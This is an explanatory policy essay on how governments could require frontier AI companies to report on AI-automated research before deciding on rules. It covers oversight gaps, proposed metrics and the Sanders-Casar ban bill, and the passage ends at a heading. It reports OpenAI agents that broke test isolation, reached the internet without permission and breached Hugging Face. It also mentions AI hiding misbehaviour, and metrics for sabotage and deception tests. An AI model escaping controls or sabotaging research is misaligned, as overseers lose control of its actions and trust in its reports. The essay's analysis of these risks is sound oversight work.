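# Government transparency into automated AI research as a basis for later regulation

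## What automated AI research is and why governments see little of it

Automated AI research is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of AI research and development, including generating ideas, writing code, running experiments and analyzing results. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have used their own models for this work for years, and since 2025 they have given them much larger parts of it. They intend to go further. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects his company to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. For now, governments rely mostly on what the companies choose to tell them about how far this automation has gone and whether it makes AI progress faster or harder to supervise.

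### Building a frontier model

A frontier model begins as a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. In a training run, the company passes huge quantities of text and other data through the network on thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm makes small changes to the values until the network responds well. A full run takes a lot of time and money, so researchers first test changes to the data, design and training method on a smaller scale. These tests make up most of the daily work. The Transformer magazine article *When AI starts writing itself* describes people adjusting settings, running thousands of tests, comparing outputs and looking for ways to get more performance out of the same hardware.

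*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI now plays some part in every stage, but a much larger part in some than in others.

People keep the most control over choosing which ideas to pursue. AI systems can generate and sort hypotheses. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment from 2025 in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, the standard tests of the field, and in some cases beat human experts. Comparing two existing ideas is a much narrower task than deciding how a company should use its chips. According to the British AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* of November 2026, AI systems in some projects propose and test their own ideas, while people set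 the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) likewise write that they know of no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, though undisclosed systems might.

Researchers have delegated more of the coding to AI than any other part of their work. Coding agents (AI systems that write, run and correct software over many steps without a person guiding each one) now write much of the program that carries out an experiment, and models generate some of the data it runs on. According to Sarma and colleagues, multiple frontier developers report that AI produces most of their new code. People still have to say what the code should do and check that the experiment tests the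 idea, and this checking may take up a growing share of researchers' time.

Running an experiment can be as simple as starting the program, but for a large training run, staff have to spread the work over many machines, watch for signs of failure and step in, often by rule of thumb, when something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which gives the company's own estimates up to October 2026, reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that consisted of monitoring a training run, 35% of those that consisted of launching one, and 25% of those that consisted of writing the software that runs a finished model for its users. AI can therefore write most of the code in an industry and still fail at most tasks of a certain kind of coding.

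In the last stage, AI systems draw charts and look for patterns across many runs, and researchers decide what to believe and what to try next. METR, a non-profit that assesses risks from AI, spent 11 weeks studying this work at Anthropic in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that people were still in control and used AI mainly as a research assistant, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

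### Three terms that people run together

Automation of AI research ranges from a researcher asking a model for hypotheses to a team of artificial researchers carrying out every stage. Recursive self-improvement refers more specifically to a loop in which an AI system builds a more capable successor, which builds the next. In the strict sense, this happens without human involvement. The loop could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s. According to Scientific American's summary, he thought that a system intelligent enough to rewrite itself would produce a smarter version, which would be even better at rewriting itself.

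Automated research can happen without recursive self-improvement. Anthropic gave a group of its agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, two human researchers had made modest progress on it in about a week, and the agents came close to solving it over more than 800 cumulative hours. The agents did real research, but people had set the problem, and the agents produced a finding about supervision rather than a new model.

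Automated AI research can also happen without an intelligence explosion. Researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, as the computer scientist John Thickstun of Cornell University points out in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), and this did not compress years of progress into months. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, a pace about twice that of a year earlier, amounts to only about two years of progress in one.

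Whether the loop becomes an explosion depends on whether AI's research speed grows faster than the difficulty of finding the next improvement. If each generation of AI does twice as much research per month as the one before, but the next improvement is also twice as hard to find, every successor takes as long to build as the last and the loop continues at a constant speed. If each generation instead halves the time to the next, from 12 months to 6, then 3, and so on, the whole endless series would fit into two years, though no real process could follow it to the end.

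The loose vocabulary creates problems for lawmaking. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak recursion", where a technology is a key input into its own production, from a strong kind. The essayist wants laws to forbid companies from letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight, but fears that alarm about recursion in general will lead to policies against any use of AI to improve AI, which is long-standing practice. If a law used "recursive self-improvement" in the loose sense, its requirements would apply to every frontier developer. If it used the strict sense, they would currently apply to none, as far as is publicly known.

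### Why this concerns governments, and reasons for doubt

If AI research speeds up, models that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons may arrive sooner. The AI Security Institute warns that AI could advance faster than people can measure its capabilities, assess its risks and test safeguards. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, told Transformer that perhaps fewer than 100 top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company with an AI as capable as they are could run thousands or millions of copies. Estimates of the effect vary widely. One study based on interviews with AI researchers puts the speed-up at a factor of 2 to 20, while Davidson considers a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year possible.

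Faster progress would also speed up defences and safety research, so the order in which dangers and defences arrive matters as much as the pace. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research will be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. For example, an AI system that hides its misbehaviour can make a safety method look successful. Faster AI research would not by itself speed up legislatures, courts or retraining schemes.

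The other concern is that people may lose track of how companies make their models. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is their term for the difference between the oversight needed and the oversight achieved. Automation could widen this gap. Agents turn out more code and experiments than staff can review, and they may reach results by methods that people find hard to follow. Researchers who no longer work hands-on may lose the detailed knowledge they need to notice errors. In Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors*, Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, describes engineers becoming "rubber stamps". If companies need far fewer researchers, a handful of people could also end up making the decisions about dangerous models, with few checks on what they decide.

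Mistakes made in this way could last, because each generation of AI shapes the next more as AI does more of the work. Research agents inside a company also pose a security risk, since they have an insider's access to its most sensitive code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromised an agent could subtly influence future systems.

Automation could also narrow the gap. Agents leave far more complete logs than any human researcher's notes, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people would not accept. Staff freed from routine coding could spend the time on review, or they could spend it making models more capable, which would increase the need for review. Nobody has shown from public evidence which effect is larger.

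There are good reasons to doubt that automation will take AI research very far very fast. Experiments need chips, and a million artificial researchers sharing a fixed supply will spend much of their time waiting. Easy improvements tend to come first, so later ones may take more effort, as in the constant-speed loop above. Some tasks also resist automation. If AI makes the tasks that fill half of a project's time ten times faster and the rest don't change, the project takes 55% of its former time, a speed-up of only about 1.8. However fast the agents become, the overall speed-up cannot pass 2 until they also take over some of the other half. Thickstun told the Los Angeles Times that earlier attempts to have AI models train and improve new AI systems had brought minor gains and no big creative leaps.

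These doubts have lost some force in 2026. The Indian Express reports that METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. That finding covers one company over 11 weeks, and future bottlenecks may not be visible yet. *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), records disagreement over how far automation could go. It also tries to identify new evidence that could help clarify the question, much of which is inside the companies.

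### Why outsiders see so little

The biggest reason governments see little of automated AI research is probably internal deployment, which is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before releasing it or without ever releasing it. Companies have reason to keep a model that speeds up research to themselves, because it is valuable as a private tool and rivals would want it. *AI Isn't Just Improving*, by exploringchatgpt, reports that 17 of 25 researchers surveyed by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding and research systems for internal use.

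Anthropic's case shows how much unreleased models can distort the view from outside. Between July and October 2026, the company finished training three models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, that it had not released when METR published its study in November. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models contradict that reading, as the newsletter thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even an official with perfect data on every released model could therefore have misjudged the most important trend, the pace of progress.

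Outsiders also cannot assume that a model used internally has the safeguards its public version would have. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (2026) reports that Alan Chan, first author of *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and fellow researcher Sam Manning say companies have often not put internal safeguards in place.

Public benchmarks do not supply the missing information. They test whether a model can do a task under set conditions. Most of these tasks are in software engineering, and few involve choosing research ideas. A high score does not show whether staff use the model for that task, how much time they lose fitting its output into their own systems, or how many of its errors get through review. Chan and colleagues found little data of any kind on these consequences.

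Governments are left with the companies' own statements, which are largely voluntary and use each company's own terms. The Los Angeles Times found that some developers use "recursive self-improvement" for any AI feedback that improves a model, while others reserve it for AI that does the whole job autonomously. When Anthropic says that its model Claude "leads" a share of its research, it means that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. OpenAI publishes how often agents succeed at tasks that would take a person a certain number of hours. Both measures are sensible, but there is no way to convert one into the other.

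Giving outside experts access helps less when the company decides what they may publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors internal test scores, data on training and interviews with staff, then redacted a majority of the evidence they had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, though he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. The risk of helping others go faster is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it is not a reason to keep them from a government that would hold them in confidence.

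The assessors' access also revealed a disagreement that the public could not have settled. Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that its models had not reached the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version of the report and other internal data, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

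Public information of this kind is scarce. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026), a TIME article of 14 October, called a report on how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to build self-improving AI "a rare look" at that work. In the same month, Sarma and colleagues wrote that, "from frontier labs to leading hardware vendors", no systematic reporting exists on the share of research that AI carries out, the computing power used for experiments directed by AI, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas that AI came up with. The third may be the most informative, since a company could automate nearly all of its coding while every important idea still came from its staff. Publications by Anthropic, OpenAI and METR in the autumn of 2026 cover parts of this list for two companies, using different measures for each.

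## Why ask for information before deciding on rules

A government that knows this little about automated AI research could limit it now, leave the companies alone, or first require them to report what they are doing and decide on rules once it has read the reports. The case for asking first rests on five claims:

1. It is still uncertain how much automated research will speed up AI progress and weaken human control over it.
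2. The evidence that would settle this is inside the companies.
3. Governments can get that evidence cheaply.
4. The evidence will arrive while there is still time to act.
5. Governments will act on it.

The claims about uncertainty, access and cost hold up fairly well, with some exceptions. Those about timing and political will are much weaker.

### Uncertain effects and uncertain rules

Chan, Winter and colleagues set out what researchers do and do not know about the possible speed-up in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026). Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, and senior staff of the companies concerned, such as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

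Their main calculation compares how much research speeds up with how much harder improvements become to find. They model the quality of AI software, A, as growing by A^(1−β) × E^λ per unit of time. E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how quickly new improvements become harder to find. If AI does all the research, better software also means a larger or more capable AI workforce, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A then becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). Researchers usually express the balance between λ and β as a ratio, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

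Chan, Winter and colleagues use economists' estimates that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. If r stayed there and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before, and AI progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. But the 90% ranges around two of the three estimates extend below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38, so the same data are also compatible with progress that slows down. The estimates may be too high, because computing power grew together with software in the years the data cover, and some of the gains credited to research may have come from the added computing power. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which would make them too low.

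The effects of rules are uncertain too. In February 2026, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* against setting safety and security standards for frontier models for now. Ball, who by July 2026 was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doubts that officials could design such standards well and thinks a bad attempt would probably make the companies' practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are feasible and which are desirable. He would leave the details to the companies and have outside auditors check whether they follow their own published plans. Without auditors, he writes, the disclosure laws in California and New York resemble a rule that Walmart must publish its income but nobody may check the number.

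Ball's doubt about officials also applies to reporting rules, though with less force. Auditors can check Walmart's income because accountants have agreed on what income is. People haven't agreed on what counts as AI doing a piece of research, so somebody has to write the definition, and a poor one would produce misleading figures. Still, a poor definition does less damage than a poor safety standard, because it mostly leaves engineers free to work as they think best, and officials can correct it in the next edition of the form.

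### What the companies know and what nobody knows

Some of the missing evidence is clearly in company records. To estimate r properly, Chan, Winter and colleagues would need to know how companies divide their research spending among staff, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. They would also like to know whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion, because the supply of chips would hold it back. If researchers can use small experiments to predict what will work at full scale, the supply of chips is much less of an obstacle. A company that has tested thousands of ideas at different scales should have much better evidence on this than outsiders do.

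Some of the relevant evidence does not exist yet. Chan, Winter and colleagues found no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, or on how much those tasks would slow the rest of the research. According to CSET, companies often have little incentive to spend resources collecting such information. A reporting law would therefore have to require them to take some new measurements as well as report existing ones.

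A company also cannot report what it has not noticed. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

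CSET's expert workshop, held in July 2025 and reported in January 2026, poses the most serious challenge to the claim that evidence will settle the matter. The participants with strong views fell into two groups. One expected rapid progress to AI far more capable than people, and the other expected slower progress that would level off while AI still fell short of people in important areas. Both groups could explain away contrary evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, those who expected rapid progress could blame the software tools and predict that performance would jump once the tools improved. When AI took over more research tasks, the first group saw momentum, while the second replied that these were the tasks easiest to describe and check. The workshop report concludes that new data may not settle the disagreement, and that an intelligence explosion may be difficult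 to detect in advance or to rule out.

The problem that workshop identified remains. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure for research that AI completes while people supervise it only at a high level. In March 2026 this was 1% of the company's research work, and by August it was 26%. Someone who expects progress to level off can accept that figure and still expect the next tasks to be much harder.

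CSET's participants nevertheless agreed that better indicators would be very valuable. Some would at least change how likely different outcomes seem. For example, if researchers keep finding that further progress requires new kinds of work that AI cannot do, people will probably stay necessary for longer. If a company gives a growing share of its computing power to experiments designed by AI, its managers evidently trust AI's judgement about what is worth trying.

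Governments can also take some actions without a forecast. Chan, Winter and colleagues propose that companies report how they supervise their research agents, where they use AI in high-stakes research decisions and what incidents have occurred. If an official learned from such a report that nobody reviews the code that trains the next model, they could object without having an opinion about r.

### The cost of reporting

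Ball estimates that audit fees average less than 0.10% of a public company's revenue. He got this figure from an AI system's analysis of regulatory filings and checked it only roughly. Even if it is several times too low, a frontier developer could afford the expense. Some of the indicators already exist in some form. CSET identifies three kinds of company information as especially feasible to collect now: the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one, measures of research progress such as how much computing power a given result requires, and researchers' impressions.

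The larger drawbacks of a legal duty to share information are harder to measure in money. Workshop participants with government experience praised the companies' willingness to share information informally. A strict legal duty could make a company more careful, for example by giving its lawyers more say over what it shares, and could fix a list of questions in law just as the important questions change. Reports could also leak and help rivals go faster. These are good reasons to keep the informal channels open, make the list easy to change and limit who sees the answers, but weaker reasons to do without a legal duty, since a company can stop sharing informally when the information becomes inconvenient.

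### When the evidence arrives

Evidence about how companies actually use AI internally tends to trail events. CSET warns that some of it could be very slow to appear, because a company might sideline its researchers well before its hiring figures change. Benchmarks can give earlier warning, but the tasks that matter most for full automation, such as choosing a research direction, may show little progress until shortly before AI can do everything. As a partial remedy, CSET suggests watching how quickly AI moves from simpler kinds of research work to harder ones.

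Officials may have less time than they are used to. In Ball's most cautious scenario, noticeably better models would come out every one to two months instead of every three to four, so an annual report would cover six to twelve of them. Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that deliberation inside the companies may fall behind, as well as safety research and public institutions. Some defences depend on slow physical work. AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one at a time.

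An example with invented numbers shows how much timing matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance that automated research leads to dangerously fast acceleration. Restricting the research does 30 units of harm whether or not the danger is real. Failing to restrict it does 100 units of harm if acceleration is dangerously fast and none otherwise. Without any report, the government should wait, because waiting does 20 units of harm on average (20% of 100) and restricting now does 30.

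Now suppose companies file a report that raises an alarm in 80% of the cases where acceleration is fast, and also in 10% of the cases where it is not. The government restricts the research only after an alarm:

- Acceleration is fast and the report catches it (16% of all cases): 0.16 × 30 = 4.8
- Acceleration is fast and the report misses it (4%): 0.04 × 100 = 4
- Acceleration is not fast but the report raises a false alarm (8%): 0.08 × 30 = 2.4
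- Acceleration is not fast and there is no alarm (72%): 0

With the report, the expected loss is 11.2, which is 8.8 less than with waiting. This assumes that the restriction arrives in time to avert all the harm. If it arrives late and averts only half, each case that the report catches brings a loss of 30 from the restriction and 50 from the remaining harm. The expected loss then rises to 19.2, only 0.8 less than with waiting, so the delay removes about nine-tenths of the report's value even though the report is just as accurate. If the restriction averted less than 45% of the harm, the government would do better to ignore the alarm.

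Other invented numbers favour other policies. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Restrict now | Never restrict | Restrict only after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers, action in time | 30 | 20 | **11.2** |
| Action after the alarm averts half the harm | 30 | 20 | **19.2** |
| The same delay, with a 40% chance of fast acceleration | **30** | 40 | 35.4 |
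| Action in time, with harm of 1,000 instead of 100 | **30** | 200 | 47.2 |
| Action in time, with a restriction that costs 80 instead of 30 | 80 | **20** | 23.2 |

Someone who thinks the possible harm is ten times larger should restrict the research at once, even if a timely report is available, because the harm in the 4% of cases that the report misses would be too great. Someone who thinks a restriction would itself do great damage should never impose one. Company reports could change people's estimates of how likely fast acceleration is. They would do much less to settle how bad the outcome would be or how much damage a restriction would do, and the political dispute is partly about these two questions.

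### Preparing tools in advance

While it gathers evidence, a government could also do preparatory work that imposes little burden, so that it can act faster when an alarm comes. The example leaves this out because it treats restriction as a single burdensome decision. Chan, Winter and colleagues recommend combining the two. They urge governments to obtain visibility, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. Progress during an explosion would outrun normal policymaking, they argue, so governments must prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence comes in. The measures they suggest include conditions for continued development, options to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and tools for verifying future agreements. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the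 paper by the research organisation where Chan works, also mentions a speed limit on the growth of capabilities. Chan, Winter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet defined precisely what would count as the start of an explosion, which remains a difficulty for this plan.

Employees of the AI companies made a similar request in "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter of 28 July 2026. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research deliberately, but did not yet ask it to slow anything down. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives had signed, and Willison (2026) put the total number of signatories at 1,324 a few days later. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks so many people could sign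 partly because the letter asked only for preparation, which they could support without agreeing on how large the risk is or when to act. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Ball also signed, which is consistent with his February essay. He still did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for how to do it.

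The signatories know the technology well, but most of their colleagues did not sign. According to an informal count that thezvi reproduces, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, signatories make up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who also signed the letter, wants to start with stronger domestic transparency about training, internal deployment, the pace of progress, risks and safeguards, because the public and policymakers cannot make democratic decisions without this information. He added that transparency would not solve an international race. Countries would also need a way to verify that others were keeping to an agreement, which takes time to build.

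Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligent AI, thought the letter far too soft. He argued that if experts disagreed about a bridge as they do about AI, with some putting the chance of catastrophe at 2–20% and others above 90%, the authorities would close it immediately. On this view, uncertainty is a reason to stop, and those who want to continue should have to supply the evidence. The comparison is fair about the burden of proof, but officials who close a bridge don't have to worry about rivals, while a country that stops developing AI has to worry that others will continue. The letter's signatories think that no company or country will slow down alone, so they want the tools to slow down together.

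### Whether governments would act

Information alone might change little because of the position the companies are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company could gain from shared restraint but stands to lose if it holds back alone. Sam Altman said after the Hugging Face breach that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt. If a company can see the danger in its own data and still feel unable to stop, reporting those data will matter only if a government acts on them.

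The American record on AI oversight is discouraging so far. In September 2026, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled their bill to ban superintelligence, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) noted that Congress had done little to rein in the industry and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. But according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Trump had signed an order in June that created a voluntary process for companies to share models with the government before release, and in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up pending oversight bills.

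Those House members cited incidents in which AI agents had escaped controlled environments, as did Sanders and Casar. The Hugging Face breach led OpenAI to pause some of its training. So far, visible accidents have moved people more than reported percentages have. A rise in an automation share from 30% to 60% would not look like an emergency to most legislators, even if it were one. This is a reason to agree in advance on how to respond to particular figures, while there is time to think calmly.

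### A ban without waiting for data

Sanders and Casar want to act now rather than wait for better figures. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The sponsors believe the companies have already supplied enough evidence, because they admit they do not fully understand their systems and several have had agents break into other companies' computers. The sponsors also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and that none has taken meaningful steps to back up that promise.

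This position is coherent if the estimated harm is large enough, as the table shows. It also doesn't depend on spotting an explosion in advance, which CSET thinks may be difficult. However, enforcing the bill would still require measurement. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The release that accompanied the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, has a narrower definition that requires the system to exceed human performance in most domains. An inspector would have to decide whether a model meets such a definition. In November, Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize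 today's AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

Casar also said that the bill would immediately halt AI's capacity to develop new AI "instead of humans". AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies while people choose the projects, so whether it already works "instead of humans" depends on which part of the work one counts. An agency would need roughly the same data to enforce such a rule as to decide whether to adopt one. The practical difference is that asking for information first lets companies carry on until someone has shown a danger, whereas the bill would stop them until the agency was satisfied that they could continue safely. How long they stopped would depend on how quickly the government could build a new department.

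### Objections to any brake

Other people oppose slowing AI down, or even preparing to. According to thezvi, some critics of the employees' letter saw any groundwork for international coordination as a step towards tyranny, and others dismissed it as an attempt by the companies to increase their profits. Competition with China is another common concern in Washington. If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, the United States could lose its lead without making the world safer.

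Supporters of a brake also acknowledge that it has substantial drawbacks. Chan, Winter and colleagues write that faster AI progress could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, so people could die because of a delay. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company except a favourite. Detailed data on each company's research would make such favouritism easier, so people who worry about abuse of a brake have some reason to worry about the reports too.

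Even a government that had ruled out every restriction could use the information. It could strengthen its computer networks before more capable hacking systems arrived, stock up on medical countermeasures, and write emergency plans for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. It would also have a better idea of how large the American lead over China is and whether that lead is growing.

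## Measuring how much of the research AI does

The automation share, the fraction of a company's AI research that AI does, is an obvious first thing for a government to ask about. It has no single value, because it depends on what counts as a piece of research and how much human supervision the work can have and still count as done by AI. For Anthropic in August 2026, one could defend a figure of zero, 26% or more than 90%.

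### Fourteen metrics

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics to track how far AI research has been automated, whether AI progress is speeding up, and whether people still have oversight of the research. Many of the metrics are relevant to more than one of these questions. If a company employs fewer researchers, for example, AI may be doing more of the work, and fewer people are left to check it.

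| | Metric | What one would measure | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests on research tasks | AI's scores on tasks such as repeating a published study or picking an idea to try | Extent, progress |
| 2 | Comparison with people | Scores of AI alone, people alone and mixed teams on the same tasks | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 3 | Staged sabotage | How often a company's safeguards catch an AI told to subvert the research | Oversight |
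| 4 | Misalignment tests | How readily models deceive, sabotage or cheat in research settings | Oversight |
| 5 | Compute efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing power needed for a given performance | Extent, progress |
| 6 | Staff surveys | Researchers' own estimates of AI use and time saved | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 7 | High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Extent, oversight |
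| 8 | Researchers' time | Hours spent on each kind of activity | Extent, oversight |
| 9 | Defects | Errors in AI-made code and analyses, by how closely people reviewed them | Oversight |
| 10 | Subversion incidents | Number and severity of real attempts by AI to subvert research | Oversight |
| 11 | Headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Extent, progress, oversight |
| 12 | Distribution of computing power | Computing power used for each activity | Extent |
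| 13 | Capital share | Computing costs as a percentage of research spending | Extent |
| 14 | Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Extent, oversight |

Ten of the metrics help measure how much of the research AI does, but none measures it perfectly, so Chan and colleagues recommend using them in combination. Test scores give the earliest warning. Working hours, headcount, computing power and spending change later, but they reflect what the company actually does.

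### Tests of research skills

For metric 1, companies or outside groups test an AI system on AI research tasks and score the results. Chan and colleagues want them to also publish people's scores on the same tasks and how long people took. Researchers use those times to calculate how long a task a model can handle. This metric is the easiest to collect, since companies already run many such tests and publish the results.

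Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that the company repeats with every new model. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training, because it depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Comparing models is more useful, because they all start from the same code.

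That test has a fixed goal and a clear score, which much of real research lacks. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, contrasts adjusting a small, old language model with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, without a clear criterion for success. Models may also have seen the answers to published tests during training, and scores vary with the software surrounding the model. Good tests also quickly become too easy. On CORE-Bench, which asks an AI system to reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, the success rate rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later, so the test could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one.

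Anthropic has also tried to test judgement. It picked 129 moments from sessions in early 2026 in which its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, had taken a direction that turned out to be a detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons and Mythos Preview 64%, but these were all cases where Anthropic already knew that the person had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model with this record could provide a valuable second opinion but would be a poor replacement for the researcher.

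Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. It measured how much the supervision closed the gap between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. The two human researchers closed 23% of the gap. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97%, using about $18,000 worth of computing power. However, people had set the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. This is good evidence that agents can do the middle of a research project, but they did not have to find a question worth asking or a way to recognise the answer, which is a large part of open-ended research.

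### Success at real work

OpenAI measures how agents do on the tasks its researchers give them, which is less artificial than a test. According to its September 2026 report, an AI agent reviews past sessions, estimates how long a person would have needed for each task and judges whether the task was completed successfully. OpenAI leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. This is sensible, but it may remove many of the more open-ended tasks, where success is hardest to recognise.

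OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Success depends about as much on the kind of work as on its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

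These percentages can mislead because researchers choose what to delegate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks as the models improved. Suppose researchers give agents 100 routine tasks in March and 50 succeed. By October the agents succeed at 80 of 100 routine tasks, so the researchers also give them 100 hard ones, of which 20 succeed. The success rate is 50% both times, although the agents have become much better and complete twice as many tasks. A company that reports success rates therefore also has to report how many tasks of each kind its staff delegated.

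On 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as an AI system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including jobs that would take an experienced researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate and no limit on how much direction the system may need. In the six months covered by the report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. In October, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that long. These figures are consistent with the announcement, since human interns also need help, but the definition is so loose that hardly any data could contradict it. A government could not use "research intern" as an indicator without adding a list of tasks and a pass mark.

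### Researchers' time

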